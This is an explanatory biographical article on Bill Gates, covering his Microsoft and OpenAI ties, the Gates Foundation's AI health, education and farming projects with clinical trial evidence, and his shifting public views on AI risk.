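# Bill Gates: Microsoft co-founder, philanthropist and commentator on AI

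## Gates at Microsoft and his link to OpenAI

Bill Gates (born 28 October 1955) is an American businessman and philanthropist who founded the software company Microsoft with his school friend Paul Allen in 1975. He chairs the Gates Foundation, the charity that he and his then wife, Melinda French Gates, set up in 2000. He also publishes essays on his website, GatesNotes, where artificial intelligence is now one of his main subjects. In 2023 he argued that the risks of AI were manageable, but since August 2026 he has argued that the world is dangerously unprepared for it.

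Gates's views on AI get attention mostly because of his position and contacts, since he is not an AI researcher and has never run an AI company. Fortune (2026) described him as having a front-row seat to the technology's greatest advances and mixing with world leaders and the chiefs of the largest technology companies. He told GeekWire in August 2026 that, of the people who run AI companies, he knew "basically everybody but Elon" (Musk). He also advises Microsoft, one of the largest backers of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He therefore hears about developments early from the people responsible, but a reader may reasonably hold his ties to some of them against him.

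The AI debate Gates has joined uses several specialized terms. A *large language model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce and interpret language. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. *Misuse* is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, such as a cyberattack or an act of bioterrorism. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their makers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are publicly available.

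### His posts at Microsoft

Gates gave up his authority inside Microsoft in steps over twenty years. He stopped working there day to day in 2008. Microsoft (2020) announced that he was leaving the board but would stay on as technology adviser, and gave the exact dates of the later steps. Press accounts often get these steps wrong, with some saying he was chief executive until 2008 and others that he cut every formal tie in 2020.

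| Post | Dates | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founder | 1975 | Wrote and sold the company's first software with Allen |
| Chief executive | Until 2000 | Ran the company |
| Chief software architect | From 2000; daily work ended 27 June 2008 | Set the technical direction of its products |
| Chairman | 1981 to 4 February 2014 | Led the board, which oversees management |
| Board member | Until 13 March 2020 | Shared in that oversight, with a vote |
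| Technology adviser | Since February 2014 | Advises the chief executive and other leaders and meets product groups, without a vote |

Gates started as a programmer. Microsoft's first product was a BASIC interpreter for the Altair 8800, an early hobbyists' computer, and Gates has said that for the first five years he reviewed every line of code the company produced and often rewrote it. He still called coding the subject he knows best in the New York Times interview that was the basis for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). When he judges AI models by how well they program, he is judging them in the one field where he can check their work himself.

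In 1991 Gates founded Microsoft Research with Richard Rashid and Nathan Myhrvold to do long-range computing research alongside universities and apply the results to products. It has since grown to more than 1,000 scientists and engineers, and its work on speech, vision, translation and machine learning was used in products such as the voice assistant Cortana and Microsoft Translator. Microsoft had run the laboratory for 28 years before it invested in OpenAI, but the AI system that most impressed Gates came from outside the company.

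The other strand is the software agent, a program that gets to know a user and carries out tasks for them. Gates wrote about agents in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead* and has returned to them consistently since. In 2017 he said he was focusing at Microsoft on natural language, virtual assistants and software that makes better use of context. *The Age of AI has Begun*, his March 2023 essay, described a personal agent that would read its owner's email and calendar and handle scheduling and shopping. He thought such an agent had become a realistic goal, although the cost of training and running models still put it out of reach. In August 2026 he told GeekWire that people would stop opening separate applications and go to their agent instead.

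### The advisory role

Gates took the advisory post in February 2014, on the day Satya Nadella became chief executive and Gates stepped down as chairman. In a video welcoming Nadella, Gates said he was "substantially increasing" his time at the company and would have over a third of his time free to meet product groups. This was a partial return for Gates, who had left daily work at Microsoft in 2008.

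In an October 2018 column, *Partners Liked Gates' New Role in 2014, And He's Still At It*, Bekker gave two reasons for the arrangement: Microsoft wanted Gates' technical judgement, and it also wanted, without saying so, to calm investors, who did not know Nadella well. By 2018 the share price had roughly tripled, investors no longer needed calming, and Microsoft rarely mentioned the role. Gates was still doing it, and said that year that he did "some architecture things on the various products".

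The fullest account of the later years is a 2024 Business Insider report, which Windows Central covered in *Bill Gates continues to 'backstage' manage Microsoft despite official departure*. People close to the company told Business Insider that Gates reviewed new products, helped recruit senior executives and strongly influenced the relationship with OpenAI. One executive said, "His opinion is sought every time we make a major change." Before the two companies became partners, Gates wrote a memo to Nadella and other executives about AI agents. After seeing GPT-4, he wrote a second on how Microsoft could use it, for instance to read and summarise email. Nadella then pressed his teams to build AI into products from cybersecurity to the Microsoft 365 office suite. Nadella reportedly kept some public distance from Gates in 2021, amid Gates's divorce and reports about his conduct towards female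 employees, but continued to take his technical advice.

That is strong testimony, but it comes from unnamed insiders, and "sought" is weaker than "followed". Gates himself wrote in March 2023 that philanthropy was his full-time job. Both accounts can be true, since an adviser can spend few hours at a company and still get a call before each large decision, but they leave it quite unclear how much he shapes what Microsoft does. He still held the post in late 2026, but the third of his time was a commitment made in 2014 and is not a current figure.

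### OpenAI and the biology exam

Gates began meeting OpenAI's team in 2016, the year after the company was founded, and later said its steady progress impressed him. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, brokered a partnership between the companies, and in 2019 Microsoft made its first large investment, of $1 billion. Nadella remembers Gates as more doubtful and has recalled him saying, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars," a quotation used as the headline of a February 2026 report on Fortune's *Bill Gates* page.

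Nadella was speaking years after the investment had paid off, and the story reflects well on him because he went ahead despite the founder's doubts. Still, his account fits what Gates did next, which was to set OpenAI a test that he expected it to take years to pass. Gates may well have admired the researchers while expecting Microsoft to lose its money. Windows Central relays the belief that he played an important part in bringing the partnership about, and insiders' descriptions of his word as "gospel". But if Nadella's memory is right, Gates's influence had limits, since Microsoft went against his advice on its largest AI decision up to that point.

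In mid-2022, Gates challenged OpenAI to train an AI that could pass the Advanced Placement exam in biology. American high-school students take Advanced Placement exams to earn college credit, and the marks run from 1 to 5. The model had to answer questions it had not been specifically trained for. Gates chose biology because he thought the exam tests critical thinking as well as recall of facts. He expected the challenge to take OpenAI two or three years.

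OpenAI came back a few months later, in September 2022, and demonstrated the model at Gates's home, where Nadella and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined him for dinner. Gates says the OpenAI team gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions from the exam, and it got 59 right. It then answered six open-ended questions in writing. An outside expert gave the whole test a 5, which Gates equates with an A or A+ in a college biology course. Afterwards the group asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room would have given.

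The model Gates saw was GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. ChatGPT had launched in November 2022 with an older, weaker model, although some accounts, including the New York Times interview, describe what Gates saw as the future ChatGPT.

The exam was a loose scientific test. Using an outside marker helped, especially for the written answers, which a friendly audience might have marked generously. But OpenAI knew the target months ahead and ran the demonstration itself, in front of the head of its largest investor. Biology exam questions and model answers also circulate widely online, and a model that has met a question in training may reproduce the answer without working it out. Gates's condition was meant to address this problem, but his account does not describe any check that OpenAI had met it. These doubts matter less now than they did in 2022, because outsiders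 could soon try GPT-4 on exams of their own choosing.

Gates wrote that the demonstration had shown him the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. The programmer Charles Simonyi had introduced him to that system of windows and icons in 1980, and it set Microsoft's agenda for the next 15 years. Gates published this account six months after the demonstration, in an essay that also set out his hopes for AI. The essay appeared on 21 March 2023, according to *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’* (Prakash, 2023).

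### His money and the conflict-of-interest objection

Critics say that Gates has too much at stake in AI to judge it fairly. Dragu (2026) made this charge in the headline of a piece for The New American, a partisan conservative magazine, *Bill Gates Joins Regulation Chorus Despite Ties to AI Funding*. Sceptics can suspect Gates of advertising a product that makes his friends and perhaps himself richer when he praises AI, and of helping established companies shut out newcomers when he asks for regulation. Klein (2026) rejects the charge in *In Defence of Bill Gates* but still calls the sceptic's case fair, on the grounds that Microsoft has backed OpenAI so heavily and that a democracy should be wary of wealth buying a louder voice.

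In August 2026, Gates wrote in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* that his views on AI "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself". The A.V. Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026) singled out that statement with some sarcasm. CTV News reported that Gates acknowledged deep financial ties to the technology industry and said the profits from his investments would go to his foundation.

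The foundation's endowment, held by a separate body called the Gates Foundation Trust, no longer includes any Microsoft shares. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise*, Microsoft made up about 27% of the trust's holdings at its peak in the third quarter of 2022. The trust began selling in the last quarter of 2023 and sold shares in every quarter after that, including about 17 million in the third quarter of 2025. It ended 2025 with about 7.7 million shares, worth $3.71 billion according to MT Newswires' *Gates Foundation Sells Remaining Stake in Microsoft* (2026), and had none by 31 March 2026. Liverance's *Bill Gates Just Warned AI Will Erase Jobs* (2026), which reviews the trust's holdings as of the end of September, confirms that it owns no Microsoft stock.

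IBTimes UK attributes the sales to the foundation's need for cash after it announced in May 2025 that it would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and then close. The selling started about a year and a half before that announcement, so this cannot be the whole explanation unless the foundation had been planning the move long before. In either case, Gates had the power to decide, because he is the trust's only trustee. An outside firm, Cascade Asset Management, manages the money, but the Gates Foundation says he is the only member of its board with any influence over the investments.

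This sale, which Klein and the headlines about a "full exit" both emphasize, answers only part of the objection, because the trust's profits pay for charity and the charge of self-interest concerns Gates's own fortune. The facts about that fortune are much less clear. Bloomberg's *What If Bill Gates Hadn't Sold His Microsoft Shares?* put his holding in September 1998 at the equivalent of 2.06 billion shares and reported that he sold the vast majority before leaving the board in 2020. Zonebourse's *Bill Gates* page lists him personally with 102,992,934 shares, or 1.39% of the company, worth about $38.4 billion at the end of June 2026.

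These two reports do not conflict, because Gates could have sold the vast majority of his shares and still own 103 million, which is 5% of what he had in 1998. If he does own that many, Microsoft accounts for nearly a third of his wealth, which Forbes estimated at $121.2 billion in November 2026. But the number may well be out of date. American securities rules require directors and anyone who owns more than 5% of a company to disclose their shares, and Gates has been neither since he left the board on 13 March 2020. Zonebourse dates its entry 13 March 2026, exactly six years later, so the entry looks very much like his last disclosure as a director carried forward automatically. He may since have sold all, some or none of those shares.

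Other parts of his fortune are more visible and have little to do with AI. His private investment firm, Cascade Investment, owns about 38% of the waste company Republic Services, a stake that Liverance calculates pays about $859,000 a day in dividends. Gates has pledged to give away virtually all his wealth by the end of 2045. This considerably weakens the charge of personal greed, though someone who plans to give away a fortune can still want it to grow.

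Since his shareholding is uncertain, what he asks governments to do is better evidence. He told GeekWire that any AI model that can design new molecules, whether free or commercial, should be under mandatory monitoring, with rules to stop a company from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. He also wants a tax on the use of AI. He has derided the voluntary testing arrangements between the White House and the industry. In December 2026, he urged lawmakers in *My open letter to Congress about AI* to begin work on seven steps in January. According to Klein, the letter's proposals include safety evaluations before frontier models are released.

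OpenAI and Microsoft would both have to obey all of these rules. The tax is the hardest to explain by a profit motive. Microsoft's AI business had annualized revenue of $37 billion by the spring of 2026, and a tax on AI use would raise the price of what it sells. The motive for the monitoring rule is more ambiguous. Large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and a rule that covers free models would heavily burden the developers of open-weight models, some of which compete with OpenAI's. A reader could therefore suspect that the rule is meant to protect OpenAI. But a rule against engineered pathogens that exempted open-weight models would be close to useless, because anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could download one.

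If Gates's ties show anywhere, it is probably in whom he criticises. In the New York Times interview he said that the industry was knowingly playing down the dangers, but he avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name and described companies as merely responding to market incentives. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Microsoft is among the firms racing to help corporate customers adopt AI that could replace many workers. Since Gates advises Microsoft, he might be expected to say something specific about its role.

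The objection also applies more strongly to what he wrote in 2023 than to what he writes now. The trust's exposure to Microsoft peaked in the same quarter as the biology exam. When he published his admiring essay six months later, the trust had not yet begun its run of sales, he was advising Microsoft on how to use GPT-4, and OpenAI had released the model only a week before. His enthusiasm therefore suited his interests in a way that his current warnings do not. This doesn't show that he was insincere, and he disclosed the meetings with OpenAI in the essay.

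Gates concedes that he may be a flawed messenger for other reasons, including his vast wealth and his record as an aggressive chief executive. A federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly under his leadership. His past contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein have also lost him an audience. He pulled out of an AI conference in February 2026 after the release of Epstein's emails. Two months before his August essay, he voluntarily answered questions from a House committee, though he was not accused of wrongdoing. None of this bears on whether he is right about AI, but it does affect how many people will listen to him on the subject.

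In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million project to improve health care in Africa with AI, Fortune reported. The partnership brought Gates closer to OpenAI, a company he wants governments to regulate. In the same quarter, the foundation's trust sold its last Microsoft shares.

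## The Gates Foundation's work with AI

The Gates Foundation, OpenAI's partner in Horizon 1000, funds work on health, education and reducing poverty. Gates has chaired it alone since Melinda French Gates left in June 2024. According to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Gates Foundation will double spending over next 20 years* (2025), the foundation gave away more than $100 billion in its first 25 years, some of it from the investor Warren Buffett. It plans to spend another $200 billion before it closes on 31 December 2045, and has settled on spending $9 billion a year (Gates Foundation, 2026).

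In September 2026 the foundation pledged at least $1 billion for AI over two years, about 6% of what it plans to spend in that time. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reports a rough split of 40% each for education and health care, and 10% each for farming and for basic data, such as datasets in languages that AI tools do not yet understand.

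### Why Gates wants AI to reach poor countries early

Gates's argument starts from a shortage of skilled people. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortfall at about 5.6 million health workers. An AI tool somewhat worse than a good doctor could greatly help patients who would otherwise see nobody, even though it adds little for those who already have a good doctor. The same reasoning applies to teachers and farm advisers. TRT World reported that Gates has described a free "virtual doctor" that anyone could reach by phone at any hour and that would remember everything a caller had told it about their health.

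He also argues that companies will not build such things for poor countries unprompted, because they focus on customers who can pay. In Rwanda in July 2026, he said that AI left to its normal course would benefit a very narrow part of the world, which he called "a great injustice", according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026).

The argument has a gap, because AI can make up for missing knowledge but not for the many other things poor clinics lack. Gates's own example in the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) shows this. He describes Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Rwanda who goes from home to home deciding whether a fever is dangerous, often without ready access to tests, medicines or a doctor. AI on her phone might recognize a dangerous pattern, tell her when to refer a patient and warn her before a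 medicine ran out, but it would not supply the test or the medicine.

In his boldest claim, Gates has written that AI could soon give farmers in poor countries better advice on weather, prices, crop diseases and soil than the richest farmers get today, as ECOticias reported. It is reasonable to expect quicker results here than in schooling, which takes years to benefit a pupil. More than 95% of African agriculture depends on rain, the Gates Foundation (2025) notes, so a better forecast can change what a farmer plants and when, and the farmer can tell from the harvest within months whether the advice was good. Gates also thinks that better tools and better seed and livestock genetics could make farming a major source of African growth. Even so, farming gets only about $100 million of the $1 billion.

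### The main projects

Horizon 1000 is the best known of the foundation's AI projects. In *A big announcement on AI in Africa*, Gates presented it in January 2026 as support for several African countries, starting with Rwanda, whose government is a partner. The tools should help nurses register patients, decide who needs care first, arrange referrals and follow-up, and look up medical information in local languages. GeekWire reported that the partners want to assist health workers, not replace them.

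In May 2026, the foundation made a larger agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Quartz (2026), the foundation contributes grants and program design, while Anthropic contributes free use of Claude and its technical staff's time. Anthropic says most of the work concerns health in poorer countries, including using computers to screen possible vaccines and drugs for neglected diseases and better forecasting where malaria and tuberculosis treatments should go. Pupils in sub-Saharan Africa and India would get apps that teach basic reading and arithmetic, and American pupils would get tutoring and career guidance. For farmers, Anthropic plans to improve Claude's knowledge of agriculture and to release datasets on local crops and tests of how well models answer farming questions.

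None of this helps people whose language the model handles badly. More than 90% of the training data for early large language models came from English-language sources. In *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, Pollard (2026) repeats an example from the Goalkeepers report in which a pregnant woman in Malawi says her waters have broken and the model translates this as having "thrown away water". A triage tool that made this mistake could miss a woman in labour.

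A week after the Goalkeepers report came out, the foundation and 59 other organizations committed to closing this gap. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, and African groups such as Masakhane and Lelapa AI. Their goal covers underrepresented languages worldwide, not only African ones. They plan to build openly licensed language data, tests that track progress, and working tools, with safeguards for privacy and consent. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) says the coalition still has to work out its structure and governance over the coming year, so for now it is closer to a statement of intent than a funded program.

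In the same week, the foundation and the African phone company MTN announced an AI service for pregnant women in Nigeria, where about 30% of the world's maternal deaths occur. Gioino (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform* that the service combines AI tools with phones and network access.

| Project | Announced | Commitment | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
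| Horizon 1000 | January 2026 | $50 million in funding, technology and support, jointly with OpenAI | 1,000 clinics and nearby communities by 2028 | Gates |
| Anthropic agreement | May 2026 | $200 million in grants, Claude credits and support over four years | Programs in health, education and economic mobility | Anthropic |
| Language commitment | September 2026 | Each signatory contributes its own resources | 3.4 billion people within five years | Gates Foundation |
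| MTN maternal health service | September 2026 | $25 million over four years | 500,000 women by 2030 | Gioino |

Horizon 1000's budget comes to $50,000 per clinic, and part of that is technology and staff time, not cash.

### Evidence from clinics in Kenya

No patient results from Horizon 1000 seem to be public yet. The best evidence on this kind of tool comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. As in much of Africa, few of the people who treat patients there are doctors. Most are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship.

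Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic patient record. Each time a clinical officer finishes a field, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model returns a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern or a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer may ignore a yellow bell but must read a red pop-up before going on, and still makes every decision.

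Two large studies have tested whether the tool improves care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

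The Gates Foundation funded the second study, a randomized trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, 102 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 in the other group (2.0%) had a treatment failure, such as death or symptoms that did not clear up.

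In those raw numbers, treatment failed slightly more often with AI, but the comparison is misleading because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the other group 401. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients recover. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily take this to mean that fewer patients in the AI group did badly, but slightly more did.

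The trial's other results were more encouraging. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were clearly more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. The model cost four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The reviewers also checked 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, though it was too small to detect rare harms.

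The most likely reason better decisions did not produce healthier patients is that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure whichever officer they saw, which left little to improve. Bilal Mateen, who co-wrote the paper on the trial, told the radio network NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, about 14 times as many as this one had. Officers also fully followed the advice in only a fifth of the red-alert cases. In addition, the reviewers graded written notes, and AI Consult points out gaps in such notes, so some of the improvement may be better paperwork. All three factors probably play a part. The researchers conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and a modest one possible.

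It is hard to know how far this carries over to Rwanda. Penda already had electronic records, regular audits and feedback for its staff, so a weaker clinic might have more to gain, or it might lack what the tool needs to work at all. Before it used any AI, Penda added simple automatic reminders to its records and ran other quality programs alongside them, and within a year its staff's adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national level, to over 90%. Clinics without such a system might do well to start with one. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably give better advice.

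There is less evidence on farming. Audible's *A Systems Approach to Agricultural AI*, a podcast episode, reports that the Indian state of Odisha has provided digital advice to seven million farmers at 18 cents each. That shows the advice can reach many people cheaply, but not that it raises harvests or incomes. The main obstacles the episode names are missing soil maps, local forecasts and registers of farmers, which a better model cannot supply.

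### Objections

Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, thinks the enthusiasm is greater than the results justify. Okumu (2026), in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, points out that the 2025 Penda study got wide attention for its fall in errors, although two studies of the same tool gave different results. The timing of Horizon 1000 supports him, since Gates announced the plan for 1,000 clinics five weeks after Agweyu and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2025. The best reply is that the tools are cheap and appear safe, and that waiting also harms patients who have no alternative. That justifies a pilot, which is what OpenAI calls Horizon 1000, but the foundation should then measure patients' health as well as the number of clinics.

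Spending on AI could also distract from larger losses in global health. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) notes that Horizon 1000 began about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. The foundation had projected that deaths of children under five would rise by about 200,000 in 2025, the first increase this century, and Gates blamed aid cuts, according to *Optimism with caveats* (Business Today, 2026). *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, has said that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

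Another concern is dependence on American companies. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic contribute is their own product, and a health ministry whose clinics rely on a donated model may have to pay whatever the company charges when the donation ends. The bill would be small at four cents a patient, and Penda designed AI Consult so that it can switch to another company's model. The problem is harder to solve with language data, because the companies need recordings and texts that only the speakers can supply. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, told the Associated Press that the industry's "original sin" was training on data scraped from the internet. Her organization nevertheless signed the language commitment, which promises consent and local ownership. The coalition has not yet written the governance rules that will determine whether communities get either.

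Another objection concerns Gates's power, since voters in Rwanda and Nigeria cannot remove him. Critics made a similar complaint in 2020, when the foundation was the second-largest contributor to the World Health Organization. In AI, the foundation pays for the projects, the main trial of such a tool and some of the journalism about them. NPR's global health team and Education Week both disclose that they receive its money, and both say that they alone control their coverage. There is no sign that the money biased the trial, whose disappointing main result appeared in a leading journal. The greater worry is that the money influences which questions get asked. A ministry with $50,000 to spend on each clinic might prefer nurses or medicines, but the foundation is offering AI.

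Gates himself has expressed doubts about AI in schools. In August 2026 he wrote that the tool that lets people learn more than ever could also lead to "many people learning less". Walsh (2026), in *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education*, reports that Gates cited a 2025 study linking heavier use of AI to weaker critical thinking, especially among the young. This link doesn't prove that AI use weakens critical thinking, because people who dislike hard thinking may also use AI more. But such an effect is plausible, since pupils who get an answer from a chatbot skip the effort that would have helped them learn.

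Gates thinks good design can prevent this. When a pupil first meets an idea, the AI should explain it fully and give questions and answers. Later, when it checks the pupil's understanding, it should hold the answer back and help the pupil work it out. This is sensible teaching, but a pupil with homework due can open a different chatbot that gives the answer at once. Gates also expects AI to free teachers to work with pupils one-on-one or in small groups. The foundation plans to spend about $400 million of its AI money on education, as much as on health care. Testing what pupils can do afterwards without the AI would show whether it has helped them learn.

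## The view that AI's risks are manageable

The foundation's AI projects make most sense if AI's risks are manageable, and in 2023 Gates argued at length that they are. He had sounded more worried in 2015, and by January 2026 he was adding qualifications. He made most of his argument on GatesNotes, his own blog, where he decides what to publish and when.

### GatesNotes as a platform

Gates launched the site in January 2010. According to The Next Web's *Bill Gates Starts a Blog* (2010), people kept asking what he was working on since leaving his full-time job at Microsoft, and he often shared the many notes he took while learning from experts. Associated Press' *Bill Gates brings far-ranging musings to the Web* (2010) listed videos, podcasts, written notes and his responses to books and online courses on the site. He now also sends a free weekly edition on LinkedIn, according to *Gates Notes*,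 a page in the newsletter directory Reletter. One recent issue described AI weather forecasts for Kenyan farmers.

The essays reach many more readers through the press. Prakash covered the March 2023 essay on the day it appeared, and Fortune printed Gates's January 2026 letter in full as *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026). Journalists had access to Gates before the August 2026 essay came out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's portrait of him was taken at his office five days before the essay's release, and Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) carried an interview on the day of release.

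Gates Ventures, his private office, runs the site and his social media accounts. Its job advertisement *Studio Manager* says these channels aim to "shape perceptions" of his vision and effectiveness, and that "we make content for one person, Bill". The Gates Foundation's 2025 job advertisement *Communications Officer, Speech Writer* describes staff writing speeches and op-eds with his private office, so some of the wording published under his name may not be his own.

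Gates therefore probably has editors, but they work for him, which makes it harder for them than for a newspaper editor to turn an essay down or send it back with awkward questions. The essays are better evidence of what Gates wants the public to know he thinks than of whether anyone tested the argument before he published it.

### Early worries about superintelligence

On 28 January 2015, Gates took questions from the public on Reddit, and one user asked how great an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he replied. He said machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Quartz's *Bill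 Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed his answer in full.

Some of those people worked at Microsoft. Eric Horvitz, a senior member of the research laboratory Gates had helped found, had said a few days earlier that he did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates: Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans*. Gates kept to his position and repeated it in another Reddit session, according to Hutt (2016) in *Bill Gates on Reddit*.

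He also predicted that within roughly ten years, computers would become very good at vision, speech and translation, and robots would be able to pick fruit and move hospital patients (Latin Post, 2015). He was right about the computers but too hopeful about the robots. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was "not quite there yet" even for warehouse work.

### "The Age of AI Has Begun"

In his essay of 21 March 2023, Gates ranked AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. His comparison of the GPT-4 demonstration with the graphical user interface was partly about how people use computers. The graphical interface let them point and click instead of typing commands, and he expected that they would eventually write requests in plain English instead of clicking.

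The essay is mostly about benefits. Gates put health first, because about 5 million children under five were dying each year, nearly all of them in poor countries. He expected AI to take over paperwork, help patients decide whether they needed treatment, and speed up drug research by predicting side effects and doses. He admitted that computers had not measurably improved pupils' results, but thought AI would change this within five to ten years by adapting lessons to each pupil and detecting when one lost interest. He was still looking for ideas on how AI could help with climate change.

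He was less cautious about the technology's faults. He expected that in less than two years developers would largely fix AI's tendency to invent facts and get maths problems wrong. Nearly three years later, he wrote that medical AI still needed to be more reliable.

Gates wrote briefly about the risk of machines running out of control. He said an AI might decide that humans were a threat or stop caring about them. But he thought the problem was "no more urgent today than it was before" the recent advances, because AI still could not control the physical world or set its own goals. He expected superintelligence to arrive, whether in a decade or a century, and asked whether people should try to prevent it. He named Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* as books that had shaped his thinking.

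His claim about urgency is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. OpenAI had just met his biology challenge much sooner than he expected, which gave him good reason to bring forward his estimate for superintelligence. That estimate, ten to a hundred years, was also too wide to show that the problem could wait.

### The Statement on AI Risk

Ten weeks later, Gates signed a much graver statement. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories includes "Bill Gates, Gates Ventures", and the organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and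 Anthropic also signed, as did Kevin Scott of Microsoft and Horvitz, who had been unworried in 2015.

An open letter in March, signed by Musk and others, had called for a six-month halt to developing more powerful systems. Many leading figures who had not signed that letter signed the new statement, including Altman, who had criticised the letter for having too little technical detail (Fortune, 2023). The statement contained no policy proposals, so Gates could sign it and still oppose a pause.

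### The argument of July 2023

On 11 July 2023, Gates published *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, the fullest account of the view he then held. He began with earlier inventions, which had also brought new dangers. The first car crash came soon after the first cars, and societies responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws rather than banning cars. People also changed their habits. Most email users, for example, learned to distrust messages from a supposed Nigerian prince.

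He also argued that AI can help counter the harms it causes. A program that finds flaws in software is as useful for repairing the software as for attacking it. He concluded that people could manage AI as they had managed other technologies if governments adapted old laws and passed new ones. He presented this as likely but not certain, and wrote that "we need to move fast".

Gates applied the argument to five risks, and for four of them he named a precedent.

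| Risk | Remedy | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes (convincing fake audio and video) and misinformation | Public scepticism, AI that detects fakes, laws on their use and labelling | Email scams |
| Cyberattacks, and an arms race in cyberweapons | AI tools that let defenders find and repair flaws first; a global agency for AI | Control of nuclear weapons |
| Job losses | Support and retraining from governments and businesses | Office computers |
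| Bias and invented facts | Better training, more diverse designers, users who check the answers | None |
| Students who do not learn to write | Lessons that use AI for drafts and have students check its facts | Pocket calculators |

He modelled the proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He expected AI to affect jobs as much as the personal computer had, but less than the Industrial Revolution. He rejected a pause because criminals, and people who wanted to use AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, would not stop.

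### Whether the comparison is fair

Cars are a good precedent for harms that are frequent, visible and limited in size. Lawmakers learned something from each crash, and they had plenty of time. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the Ford Model T went on sale. Scams and faked homework are similar, since a society can suffer thousands of them while it improves its defences. Learning from accidents fails if the first serious one is an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off.

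Computers are a closer match for AI, particularly in office work. But people still had to do the thinking when a word processor took over the typing. The dispute was about whether AI would also leave the thinking to people, so the precedent could not settle it. Gates has since stopped comparing AI with earlier inventions, as Axios reported in August 2026.

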